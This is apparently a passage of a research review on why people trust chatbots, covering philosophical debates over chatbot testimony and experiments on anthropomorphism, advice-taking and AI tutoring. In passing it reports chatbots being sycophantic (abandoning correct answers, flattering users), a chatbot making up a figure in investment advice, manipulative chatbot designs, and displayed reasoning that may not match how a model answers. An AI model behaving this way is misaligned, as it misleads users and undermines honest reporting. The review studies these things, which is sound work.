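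Researchers disagree about whether the concept of epistemic trust can be applied to AI unchanged. *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy* applies it directly, on the grounds that a tool for gaining knowledge has to earn epistemic trust. In *Human-Like Epistemic Trust?*, Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues (2025) argue that some conditions of epistemic trust become problematic when the source is a conversational AI, so the concept has to change. They compare an approach that separates an AI's real abilities from its simulated ones with one that focuses on the relationship, then propose treating the AI as a fictional character. In DSI Insights' *AI in psychotherapy* (2025), Jana Sedlakova recommends thinking of the AI this way rather than as a digital therapist, and wants developers to be open about the simulation.

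Sweeney (2026), in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, describes the wider disagreement over whether it is appropriate to trust a chatbot. Some philosophers think it isn't, because a chatbot can't take responsibility, have a good character or care about anyone's interests. Others reply that people don't check for these things in each other either, but simply trust those who appear trustworthy and behave as expected. The second group may well be right about how trust arises. That would explain over-trust but would not justify it, because fraudsters also appear trustworthy.

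### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Philosophers of language have a related dispute about whether chatbots tell people things at all. Many start from Paul Grice's view that speakers mean something by intending to affect a listener's mind, partly by having the listener recognise that intention. A teacher who says "The stove is hot" wants a child to believe it, and the child believes it partly because he sees that she wants him to.

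There are reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Stone and Stojnić explain that developers train them to produce text that human raters would judge a good continuation of a conversation. This training rewards particular strings of words, but it doesn't necessarily reward getting a particular user to believe a particular fact. Critics such as Emily Bender and colleagues conclude that the meaning readers find in the output is an illusion.

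Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them. They imagine a doctor who means to text her child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed an instruction, even though the doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything. In the same way, a chatbot's sentence about the capital of Spain can be true or false whatever produced it. Otherwise nobody could complain that ChatGPT's claims about Guinzburg's essays were false.

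Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, prefers to say that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, whereas Mallory thinks she was imagining a listener while knowing there was none. Mallory also thinks people can learn real facts through such games, as when someone remembers Italy's shape by imagining a boot. Shevlin doubts that users can keep up this attitude with systems designed to seem human.

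Even if a chatbot's output has meaning, it may not be an assertion, because a speaker who asserts something also vouches for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only something others can sanction can make assertions, and that language models don't meet this condition, although people can use them to make assertions of their own. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral argument for the same conclusion. A cooperative speaker respects the listener by taking their goals into account and acting accordingly, and anyone who receives that respect in a joint activity ought to return it. Users don't owe language models this respect, so the models can't be showing it and are not cooperative speakers. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and calls chatbots "proto-assertors".

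Almotahari quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee speaks it but not when a computer says the same words over the same loudspeaker, given that passengers learn the same thing. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, passengers are learning from it in a different way. He suggests that chatbots might be indicators, like reliable clocks, whereas people are informants.

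This distinction matters for vigilance because a clock only has to work, while an informant also has to be honest. If chatbots are indicators, like clocks, users are right to check only for accuracy, as long as nobody has tampered with the chatbot. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues, however, that people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot unless they treat the chatbot itself as the speaker. If so, someone who agrees with Almotahari in theory may still respond to a chatbot as an informant when using one. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares chatbots with more familiar sources and finds that they present a new problem, which the usual ways of choosing whom to believe don't settle.

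### Believing a machine because it is a machine

The main rival to Fonagy's explanation is that seeing a mind in a chatbot reduces trust instead of increasing it. Someone with aims of their own can lie, so seeing a chatbot as an agent might make users more suspicious, as it seemed to with the children whose partner laughed at them. Nobody suspects a calculator of lying, because it has no aims, and people may over-trust chatbots because they see them the same way.

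The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine's output has the qualities they expect of machines, such as accuracy and objectivity. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale for measuring it and finds six groups of labels behind it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. It can also count against a machine, because rigidity is a drawback when the question is about grief or good taste. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it contains errors. It can come from the machine heuristic, haste or boredom.

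Several findings fit this explanation. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people thought algorithms' decisions were less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human decisions. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, one participant took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". Another, who rated their own knowledge of AI at one out of five, would have believed a chatbot's flattering claim that they were in the top 1–2% without any specific evidence. The study reports that only a few participants reacted this way. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, related trust to seven perceived qualities of ChatGPT, which together accounted for 44% of the differences in trust. How human it seemed was not a significant predictor.

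Experiments that change the label have had mixed results. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults fact-checks from a human or an AI, and found that trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive machine heuristic. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that people noticed whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently prefer either. In an unplanned analysis, the label made a difference only among people who scored high on the machine heuristic. The label may be losing whatever effect it had as AI becomes ordinary.

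Chatbots are often sycophantic, so it is a mistake to treat them like calculators, which give everyone the same answer. Stone and Stojnić summarise research showing that many chatbots praise work more highly when the user has a stake in it, abandon correct answers when challenged, and repeat users' misconceptions. Training on the preferences of human raters can produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive. A company can also use a chatbot to serve its own interests. Users who stop checking for honesty because they believe a machine can't lie will miss both problems.

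The two explanations can both be true. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that participants missed some errors in chatbots' answers even though they knew the purpose of the experiment, and attributes such mistakes partly to fluent, human-seeming language. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a cooperative tone may lower vigilance, and cites research in which users who knew that chatbots make things up still checked their answers closely only when the stakes were high. A user might therefore stop worrying about a chatbot's honesty because it is a machine, and about its competence because it writes like an expert.

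### What each account predicts

Suppose an experimenter gives four groups the same advice, some of it wrong. Two groups get it in plain sentences. The other two are addressed by name and also get warm replies and an accurate paraphrase of their worries. In each style, one group believes the advice comes from a person and the other believes it comes from an AI. Suppose also that people who are not especially open to advice accept 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. If something lowers their criterion for accepting advice by half a standard deviation, without improving their judgement, they accept 77% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong.

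The table shows how much wrong advice each group should accept. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the accounts.

| Account | Plain, from a person | Warm, from a person | Plain, from an AI | Warm, from an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signals are triggers | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| People infer an intention to inform | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40–60% |
| People trust machines as neutral | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40–60% |

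If the signals are triggers, only the style matters, so telling users that the source is an AI changes nothing. If people infer an intention to inform, they should follow a person more than an AI, unless the AI's warmth convinces them that it means to inform them. If they trust machines as neutral, the AI label should make them accept more advice, and warmth should either have no effect or reduce that increase by making the machine seem to have motives. The most informative comparison is therefore between an AI with warmth and one without it. If warmth increased acceptance, that would count against the neutral-machine account, and the experimenter could then check whether the increase occurred only among users who had come to believe that the AI meant to inform them.

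All three accounts predict a change only in the criterion for accepting advice, so users who take more good advice also accept more errors. But seeing the chatbot as an agent might help users tell good advice from bad if it makes them suspicious. Someone who wonders what a chatbot is up to could reject everything, which is only a stricter criterion, but could also read more carefully and catch errors that others miss.

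Experimenters testing the inference account need to ask users what they think the chatbot wants. Under this account, users should trust an AI more if it seems to want to help, and less if it seems to want to sell something. If a study makes a chatbot look more like an agent without asking that question, a supporter of the account could explain either a rise or a fall in trust. Labelling the chatbot as an AI may also change nothing under any of the accounts, because most people who open a chatbot already know that it is an AI. A label that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that the signals are triggers.

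The accounts also disagree about people with high epistemic mistrust. They should be as wary of a chatbot as they are of people if they see it as one more agent, but may prefer it to people if they see it as a neutral machine. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) supports the second possibility, at least for decisions about which online posts to remove, since users who distrusted other people tended to think better of machines. But Yirmiya and Fonagy warn that in therapy, a machine that imitates concern could remind trauma survivors of a parent who was incapable of concern.

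## Do adults take more advice from an AI they credit with a mind?

Adults seem to take more advice from an AI they think is intelligent, but no more from one they think can feel. The main evidence is an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which people compared countries' populations with help from what they believed was ChatGPT. It measured both what people thought of the AI's mind and whether they followed its advice, which few studies do.

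Older research on cars and robots had suggested, more simply, that people trust anything humanlike. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley. People who drove a car themselves trusted it least, people in a self-driving car trusted it slightly more, and people in a self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice trusted it most. These features may have made the car seem cleverer, kinder or more alive, and the experiment can't show which of these impressions mattered. Kulms and Kopp found in 2019 that a humanlike agent affected the trust people reported more than their behaviour, which depended more on how accurate the agent's advice was.

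### Intelligence, feelings and switching

Colombatto and colleagues' participants each answered 40 population questions. About half rated ChatGPT's mental capacities before the task and the rest afterwards.

Participants switched on 58% of disagreements on average, but the standard deviation was about 37 percentage points, so many must have switched nearly always or nearly never. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more. Of two people who both think ChatGPT has almost no feelings, one who rates its intelligence 25 points higher on the 100-point scale would have a switching rate about 8 percentage points higher.

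For experience, the capacity to feel, the statistical model gives a slope of −1.04, or about one percentage point less switching for each extra point of attributed feeling. This slope applies only where the intelligence rating is zero, because the model lets the experience and intelligence ratings interact. If the researchers centred the ratings by subtracting the average from each, zero would represent a typical participant. They do not say whether they did, but the size of the coefficients suggests that they used the raw ratings. In that case, −1.04 describes someone who gave ChatGPT an intelligence rating of zero, which the scale did not offer.

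On that reading, the slope for experience is −1.04 + 0.01 × the intelligence rating. It is about −0.45 at the average intelligence rating of 59 and close to zero at 100. These figures are rough. The published interaction is rounded to 0.01, so the slope at the average could be anywhere from −0.75 to −0.16. The interaction was not significant in the main analysis, though a second analysis of individual choices found strong evidence for it. The safest conclusion is that people who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took slightly less of its advice, perhaps mainly if they didn't think it was very intelligent.

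Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts. The result may also reflect what sort of person attributes feelings to a chatbot. Participants who often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, credited ChatGPT with more consciousness and took less of its advice, while those who often used assistants like Siri or Alexa took more of its advice. How often people used ChatGPT and similar chatbots was not reliably related to how much consciousness they credited it with or how much of its advice they took.

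Participants also rated separately whether ChatGPT was conscious. About 43% gave the lowest possible rating, and the median was 6 out of 100. This rating had a correlation of −0.10 with advice-taking, which is too weak to show whether the true relationship is slightly negative or absent. The researchers had already more than doubled their planned sample of 200 because the first results were inconclusive. A positive relationship is much less likely, since the data were about 50 times as probable if there was no relationship as if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues point out that consciousness ratings rose with ratings of both intelligence and experience, which were linked to advice-taking in opposite directions and so could cancel out.

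### What people say about trust

People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow its advice more. A researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that believing an AI is conscious makes people rely on it. Questions about trust can still be useful, though. When Colombatto and colleagues asked how much people trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task, the answers correlated with switching at 0.58.

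People can also keep using a chatbot they say they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. A medical student asked a chatbot for investment advice and found out only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. He carried on using it as before, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Beacock and colleagues found that many users put up with errors because they felt AI made them more capable.

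### Does thinking it clever make people follow it?

Colombatto and colleagues measured people's opinions of ChatGPT but did not try to change them, so their results can't show that attributing intelligence to ChatGPT causes people to take its advice. People who are enthusiastic about technology might do both. People might also follow the advice first and then decide that ChatGPT is clever, although average ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the task.

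It is also unclear what the intelligence ratings measured. The ten items included "knowing" and "memory", which are signs of competence, but also "choosing", "deciding" and "planning", which suggest an agent with aims. A single score for all ten items can't separate people who switched because they thought ChatGPT knew a lot of geography, and so used it much like an atlas, from people who switched because they thought it had decided to help them, as a teacher would. No item covered whether ChatGPT wanted to inform anyone. Children's belief that a robot knew the answers predicted their trust in it, but their belief that it could think did not, so adults' decisions to switch may also depend mostly on how competent they think ChatGPT is.

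### Giving the machine a voice

Experiments that change how an AI comes across can test cause and effect. In the largest one using a chatbot's voice, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 American adults asked an imitation chatbot 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. One question was whether to take the drug Topamax while already taking Tylenol. Everyone got the same answers apart from the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the answers aloud.

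The voice made the chatbot seem more human, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25, and participants who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the chatbot as more trustworthy overall or less risky to rely on, and they were generally no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The word "I" did not make the chatbot seem more human, and its effect on trust depended on the subject. When the chatbot used "I", people rated its medication answers as more accurate and less risky, but its career answers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the medication answers sound like an expert's and the career answers sound like somebody's opinion. Participants may also have stopped noticing the phrase because it opened all 20 answers.

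People who found the chatbot more human did rate it as more trustworthy, whichever version they used. But one of the five items on the humanness scale asked how competent the chatbot was, so some of this correlation just reflects people trusting a source they think is competent.

The 2026 paper by Cohn and her colleagues re-analyses data from 1,485 of the same participants to compare generations, so it is not an independent replication. The voice raised ratings of humanness and accuracy at every age. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the chatbot lower than older people did on humanness, trustworthiness and accuracy. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), apparently an earlier summary of the same work, reports 1,530 participants and likewise no general effect of "I".

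Participants only said how accurate the answers seemed. They never had to act on an answer or choose between it and their own, and the researchers did not compare right answers with wrong ones. So these findings do not show that a voice makes people follow bad advice.

### More human, but no cleverer

Other design features do more than the word "I" to make a chatbot seem human. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* compared eight versions of an AI assistant.

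In this 2026 experiment, humanlike writing made an assistant seem more human, but a human name and photograph made little difference when it wrote like a machine. However, the design explained under 2% of the differences between people's ratings.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) changed many features of a chatbot at once. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

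Participants rated the humanlike version 0.39 points higher for humanness on a five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. They then played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. They did send the humanlike version more messages, so the design affected some of their behaviour.

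This fits Colombatto and colleagues' findings, since a design that left perceived intelligence unchanged also left trust unchanged. But entrusting points to a partner shows whether people expect fair treatment, not whether they believe what the partner says. The average may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design raised stated trust among Brazilians, while one of the humanlike versions lowered it among Japanese participants. Each version had about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

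Their earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries shows how much answers about an AI's mind depend on the question. On a five-point scale, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. When the researchers asked people to say in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 24% how well it understood their point of view. People may therefore rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought about it while chatting, which would help explain why such ratings predict behaviour so poorly.

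Warmth does seem to raise stated trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what someone thinks or feels) predicted both how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not how human the chatbot seemed. The result for warmth doesn't contradict the negative link between attributed feelings and advice-taking, because a user can enjoy a friendly manner without believing that the machine has feelings.

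### Machine, tool or companion?

Researchers can also change what people believe about an AI without changing the AI itself. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) made three videos, each under five minutes long, for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. One explained how language models work as machines, another presented them as tools for getting things done, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions. In the first study, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or none, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

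The video describing AI as a companion raised ratings of its cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, from 4.5 to 5.0, and of its emotional capacities from 1.6 to 2.2. It did not raise trust. People who watched it said they trusted a model's output less (4.3) than people who watched the video describing AI as a useful tool (4.8).

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affected how much people relied on an AI. They gave 604 new participants eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a made-up AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers.

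The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but people relied on Theta to the same extent whatever they had watched. They agreed with it 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video.

The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers but only 57% of its contradictory ones, a wider gap than in the other groups. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking of AI as a machine keeps people vigilant. If they are right, this counts against the idea that people over-trust chatbots because they see them as neutral machines. But the video also explained how models produce text, which may have taught viewers what to look for.

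Contradictory answers in this experiment were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so spotting contradictions would not have helped these participants get more answers right. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is usually a better sign that an answer is wrong.

The second study also shows that using an AI can change how clever people think it is. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated Theta's cognitive capacities after working with it gave an average of 5.4, while those who had not yet used it gave 5.8. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Using the AI made no difference to ratings in the countries task, perhaps because its errors there were less obvious than Theta's. A correlation between attributed intelligence and reliance may therefore partly reflect people's experience of how good the advice is.

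### What does the AI want?

The videos described what an AI is, but telling people about its motives comes closer to testing whether they accept advice because they infer an intention to help. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told participants that a chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives. All of them then talked to the same AI, which offered mental health support. People who thought it cared found it more trustworthy. This appears to be the experiment on benevolent AI that Yirmiya and Fonagy cite.

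According to MIT News, most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did. The main comparison was between people who came to believe different things, and some may have decided that the AI cared because they had enjoyed the conversation. The random assignment shows that a description can shape people's impressions, but it doesn't show that belief in a caring motive produced all the extra trust.

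The uneven response to the descriptions matters for vigilance because a company that describes its chatbot as caring can expect most users to agree. A warning that a chatbot is manipulative, however, may not convince most of them if the conversation seems harmless. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured impressions of the chatbot, so their results don't show whether people who thought it cared would have accepted false statements from it.

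### Signs of ability and visible reasoning

If trust depends on perceived intelligence, signs of ability should increase it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, an experiment with 270 American Reddit users. An assistant appeared beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. It either only summarised the post, or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Half the participants also saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which explained the assistant's output.

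People noticed when the assistant did three things instead of one, but did not reliably think it was more intelligent. The explanation had no effect on perceived intelligence, though about a quarter of the people who received it said afterwards that they hadn't. Neither the number of things the assistant did nor the explanation reliably changed trust.

The correlations in the same experiment are more informative about perceived minds. Mao and colleagues divided trust into ability (whether the assistant seemed competent), integrity (whether it seemed principled) and benevolence (whether it seemed concerned for the user's interests). People who thought the assistant was intelligent rated it higher on all three, especially ability. Once the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, people who found the assistant more humanlike rated it higher only on benevolence. Finding an assistant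 humanlike may therefore ease worries about its motives without making it seem more competent. All these ratings came from a single survey, so they can't show which impression came first.

Many chatbots now display something more elaborate than Mao's panel. A model's chain of thought is the text it generates before it answers, and users often see a summary of it or a label such as "analysing". In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this display encourages people to defer to AI, though they don't test this in an experiment. They note that the displayed steps may not match how the model reached its answer. They argue that because the steps read like a person thinking aloud, they make the AI look like something that could take over a judgement.

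Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to an AI when they see a mind in it and also think it knows better than they do. Seeing a mind is not enough on their account, because everyone agrees that other people have minds, yet few would ask a random stranger to work out a drug dose. They therefore call it a vehicle for deference and not a driver. This fits the results for intelligence and experience well. A weakness is that people also rely on calculators without seeing a mind in them, so seeing a mind may be unnecessary for simple factual tasks.

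The cited evidence is suggestive at best. In some of the research, an explanation raised trust in an AI even when the explanation's content was random, but Mao's explanation did not raise trust. Fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries reportedly click through to check a source. Most of those who don't click may just be in a hurry, so the figure is weak evidence about whether they see a mind in the summary. A direct test would show the AI's reasoning to some users and hide it from others, while giving both groups the same final answers, some of them wrong.

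### Which kind of mind, and for which questions?

On short factual questions, people take more advice from an AI when they think it knows the answer, but believing that it has feelings or is conscious does not make them take more. On personal questions, an AI's apparent motives may matter more, since people seeking emotional support rated a chatbot higher when they thought it cared. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing an AI has feelings might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. But the evidence for this consists of ratings, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to follow personal advice that might be wrong.

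It is harder to tell whether crediting an AI with a mind makes people worse at judging its advice or just more willing to accept it, because only two of the studies gave people both right and wrong advice.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Did they compare right and wrong advice by attributed mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Nothing | Switching to the AI's answer | No, although people received both |
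| Chen and colleagues | Video watched beforehand | Agreement with the AI's answer | No, although people received both |
| Cohn and colleagues | Voice and the word "I" | Ratings | No |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Humanlike design | Ratings and a trust game | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Description of the AI's motives | Ratings | No |
| Mao and colleagues | Functions and explanation | Ratings | No |

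The averages from the countries task suggest that participants could hardly tell right advice from wrong. The advice was about as accurate as the participants, so when the two disagreed, the advice was right about half the time. Given how often participants switched answers and how little their scores improved, they must have accepted about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong, which is a d′ of about 0.07.

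Anyone who took more advice in this task without being better at telling good advice from bad would have gained about as many right answers as they lost. Suppose two people each disagree with the AI 15 times, and one switches to its answer four more times than the other. The extra switches would bring roughly two correct answers and two errors. Participants who thought ChatGPT intelligent probably accepted more errors for this reason, but their total scores did not necessarily fall.

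It was also reasonable for participants to expect good advice, since the real ChatGPT would probably have known far more about populations than the earlier participants whose answers the researchers used as advice. Participants who received more accurate advice on average did not accept more of it, and acceptance did not fall in the second half of the task. But they were not told the right answers, so they had little chance to find out how good the advice was.

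In Chen's study, people agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The difference was not statistically reliable, and Chen and colleagues think some of the wrong answers matched what people already believed. Participants gave no answer before seeing Theta's response, so we can't tell from these figures how many people it misled. The researchers left the combined effect of video and correctness out of their main analysis because they had chosen questions that few people could answer.

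Colombatto and colleagues' data are more likely to settle the question. Their 410 participants disagreed with the AI about 6,300 times, and the researchers have published the anonymised records. Anyone could use them to check whether people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent accepted more of the wrong advice in particular, or more of both the right and the wrong advice.

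## Do adults learn more from an AI that seems human?

People can take an AI's advice without learning from it, as when a student copies a chatbot's solution and then can't solve the next problem. Researchers who study learning therefore test students without the AI's help. Retention tests measure how much of the lesson students remember, and transfer tests measure whether they can apply it to a new problem. Transfer is closer to what Fonagy means by epistemic trust, which includes being willing to apply what one hears to other situations.

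### Better practice, worse exam

In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), about a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without AI, then took a test without it. According to the Hechinger Report's *Does AI actually help students learn?*, students who could use ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Another group used the same model, GPT-4, set up to give hints instead of solutions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that this group solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI and did not do detectably worse on the test.

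These percentages are relative. If students without AI solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 in the exam, students with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 59 and scored about 50. The group with hints would have solved about 91. Someone who looked only at the practice results would have concluded that both chatbots taught very well.

Both groups used the same model, so the difference between them probably came from whether it gave them solutions. An experiment on how human a tutor seems has to keep the amount of help constant, because differences in help could easily hide any effect of the tutor's manner.

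### Why social cues might help

The educational psychologist Richard Mayer and his colleagues developed social agency theory to explain why a humanlike teacher on a screen might teach better. In this theory, cues such as a human voice or a gesture make learners feel they are in a conversation. People expect a conversation to make sense, so they work harder to understand what the speaker means. That effort should help them connect the lesson to what they already know, which matters most when they face a new problem.

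Like natural pedagogy, social agency theory starts from a signal that someone is addressing the learner. But Mayer's signal makes people put in more effort, whereas Csibra and Gergely's also leads them to take the lesson as general and worth knowing. Mayer's theory leaves open whether the learner must believe that the teacher has a mind.

Other theories predict less benefit. Cognitive load theory holds that people can keep only a little in mind at once, so an animated professor who waves and smiles may take up attention that the lesson needs. Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people already treat computers socially, in which case making a computer seem more human should add little.

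### Friendly wording and cartoon teachers

Early experiments supported Mayer's view. In 2003, he and his colleagues taught 40 psychology students how lightning forms, and those who heard a human voice did better on tests of retention and transfer than those who heard a machine voice. But when Chiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2020 with 98 adults and a much better synthetic voice, people learned equally well from both voices. The students in 2003 may have learned less from the machine voice simply because it was unpleasant to listen to.

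*Designing instructional text in a conversational style* (Ginns, Martin and Marsh, 2013) pooled experiments on wording. Teacher magazine's *Engaging students through a conversational writing style* explains that the changes were small. Researchers replaced the third person with "I" and "you", spoke directly to the reader, were more polite or let more of the author's personality show. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2021) pooled 32 comparisons of lessons with and without an on-screen character, covering 2,104 learners.

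Both teams report effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The table converts the effect sizes into marks on an imaginary test. Students in the ordinary lesson average 60 on this test, with a standard deviation of 15, and half of them score above 60.

| What the lesson adds | Effect size | Average mark | Students above 60 |
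|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording (retention) | 0.30 | 64.5 | 62% |
| Conversational wording (transfer) | 0.54 | 68.1 | 71% |
| Any on-screen character | 0.20 | 63.0 | 58% |
| A flat (2D) character | 0.38 | 65.7 | 65% |
| A three-dimensional character | 0.11 | 61.7 | 54% |

The result for wording is the best support for social agency theory, because the gain was larger for transfer than for retention. Students learned more from the conversational versions and rated them as friendlier, but did not reliably find them more interesting or more helpful.

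However, the effect was small, and it was not significant in studies that lasted more than 35 minutes, which is shorter than most classes. ACU's *Spoken language*, a guide to teaching research, also notes signs of publication bias, meaning that journals may have published the successes and left out the failures. Chatbots already write to "you" in a conversational style, so they may already provide any benefit of this wording.

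The on-screen characters offer less support. Castro-Alonso and colleagues mostly compared a character with no character, so their average of 0.20 doesn't show that being more human helps. Schneider, Häßler and colleagues (2019) asked that question in the title of their paper, *The more human, the higher the performance?* The pooled studies suggest the answer is usually no. People learned no more from characters that could direct their gaze than from those that couldn't, and gestures, facial expressions and type of voice made no reliable difference either. Two-dimensional characters did better than the more elaborate three-dimensional ones, but the difference was barely significant and came from comparing different studies.

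Individual experiments have had mixed results. Castro-Alonso and colleagues describe work by Schneider and others in which adding eyes and a smile to pictures of robots helped people learn from a text. *The interaction effect of pedagogical agent and emotional feedback on effective learning* (2025) found that an on-screen character that gave feedback lowered transfer scores and left retention unchanged. Zhao, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gave college students a video lesson on chemical bonds from either a real or an animated instructor, and found no significant difference in retention or transfer.

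### Tutors built on language models

Those animated characters mostly recited a script, whereas a language model can respond to a student's mistakes. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The AI tutors planned lessons, taught by text chat and wrote practice problems. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions each student had got wrong beforehand. Students improved by equivalent amounts with either kind. This suggests that having a human teacher is not a large part of what makes teaching work. However, the AI and human tutors did not teach the same lesson, so the AI tutors may have offset a human advantage with better explanations or practice problems.

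In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi had 165 pupils in five British secondary schools learn mathematics by text chat. Pupils tutored by the LearnLM model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it, so the trial provides little evidence about what pupils would learn from a chatbot's uncorrected mistakes.

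*AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) comes closer to holding the lesson constant. A university lecturer taught one group in person, while an AI teacher gave another group the same slides and script in a copy of the lecturer's voice. The AI group learned more, but its students could also interact with the AI and felt more in control of the lesson. The result therefore favours an interactive format and doesn't show that students prefer machines.

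AI-made teaching videos have worked about as well as human-made ones. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026) describes a management course in which 447 people watched videos made by humans or generated with AI, including the presenter. Test scores were equivalent, although people liked the human videos slightly more, so enjoyment ratings alone would have been a misleading measure of learning.

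The largest trials don't show whether seeming human matters, because they test access to AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveyed trials that tested students without help, and all of them compared AI with no AI. The trials do show that other factors affect learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which involved 7,200 students, found better results in supervised exams when lecturers designed the AI tools for their own courses. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most promising signs of lasting gains when an AI tutor was part of a programme that made students master each type of problem, though even those gains were only marginally significant. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that the benefits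 depend on teaching structure and student engagement, and they found little evidence on transfer or delayed retention.

### The same words from a person or a machine

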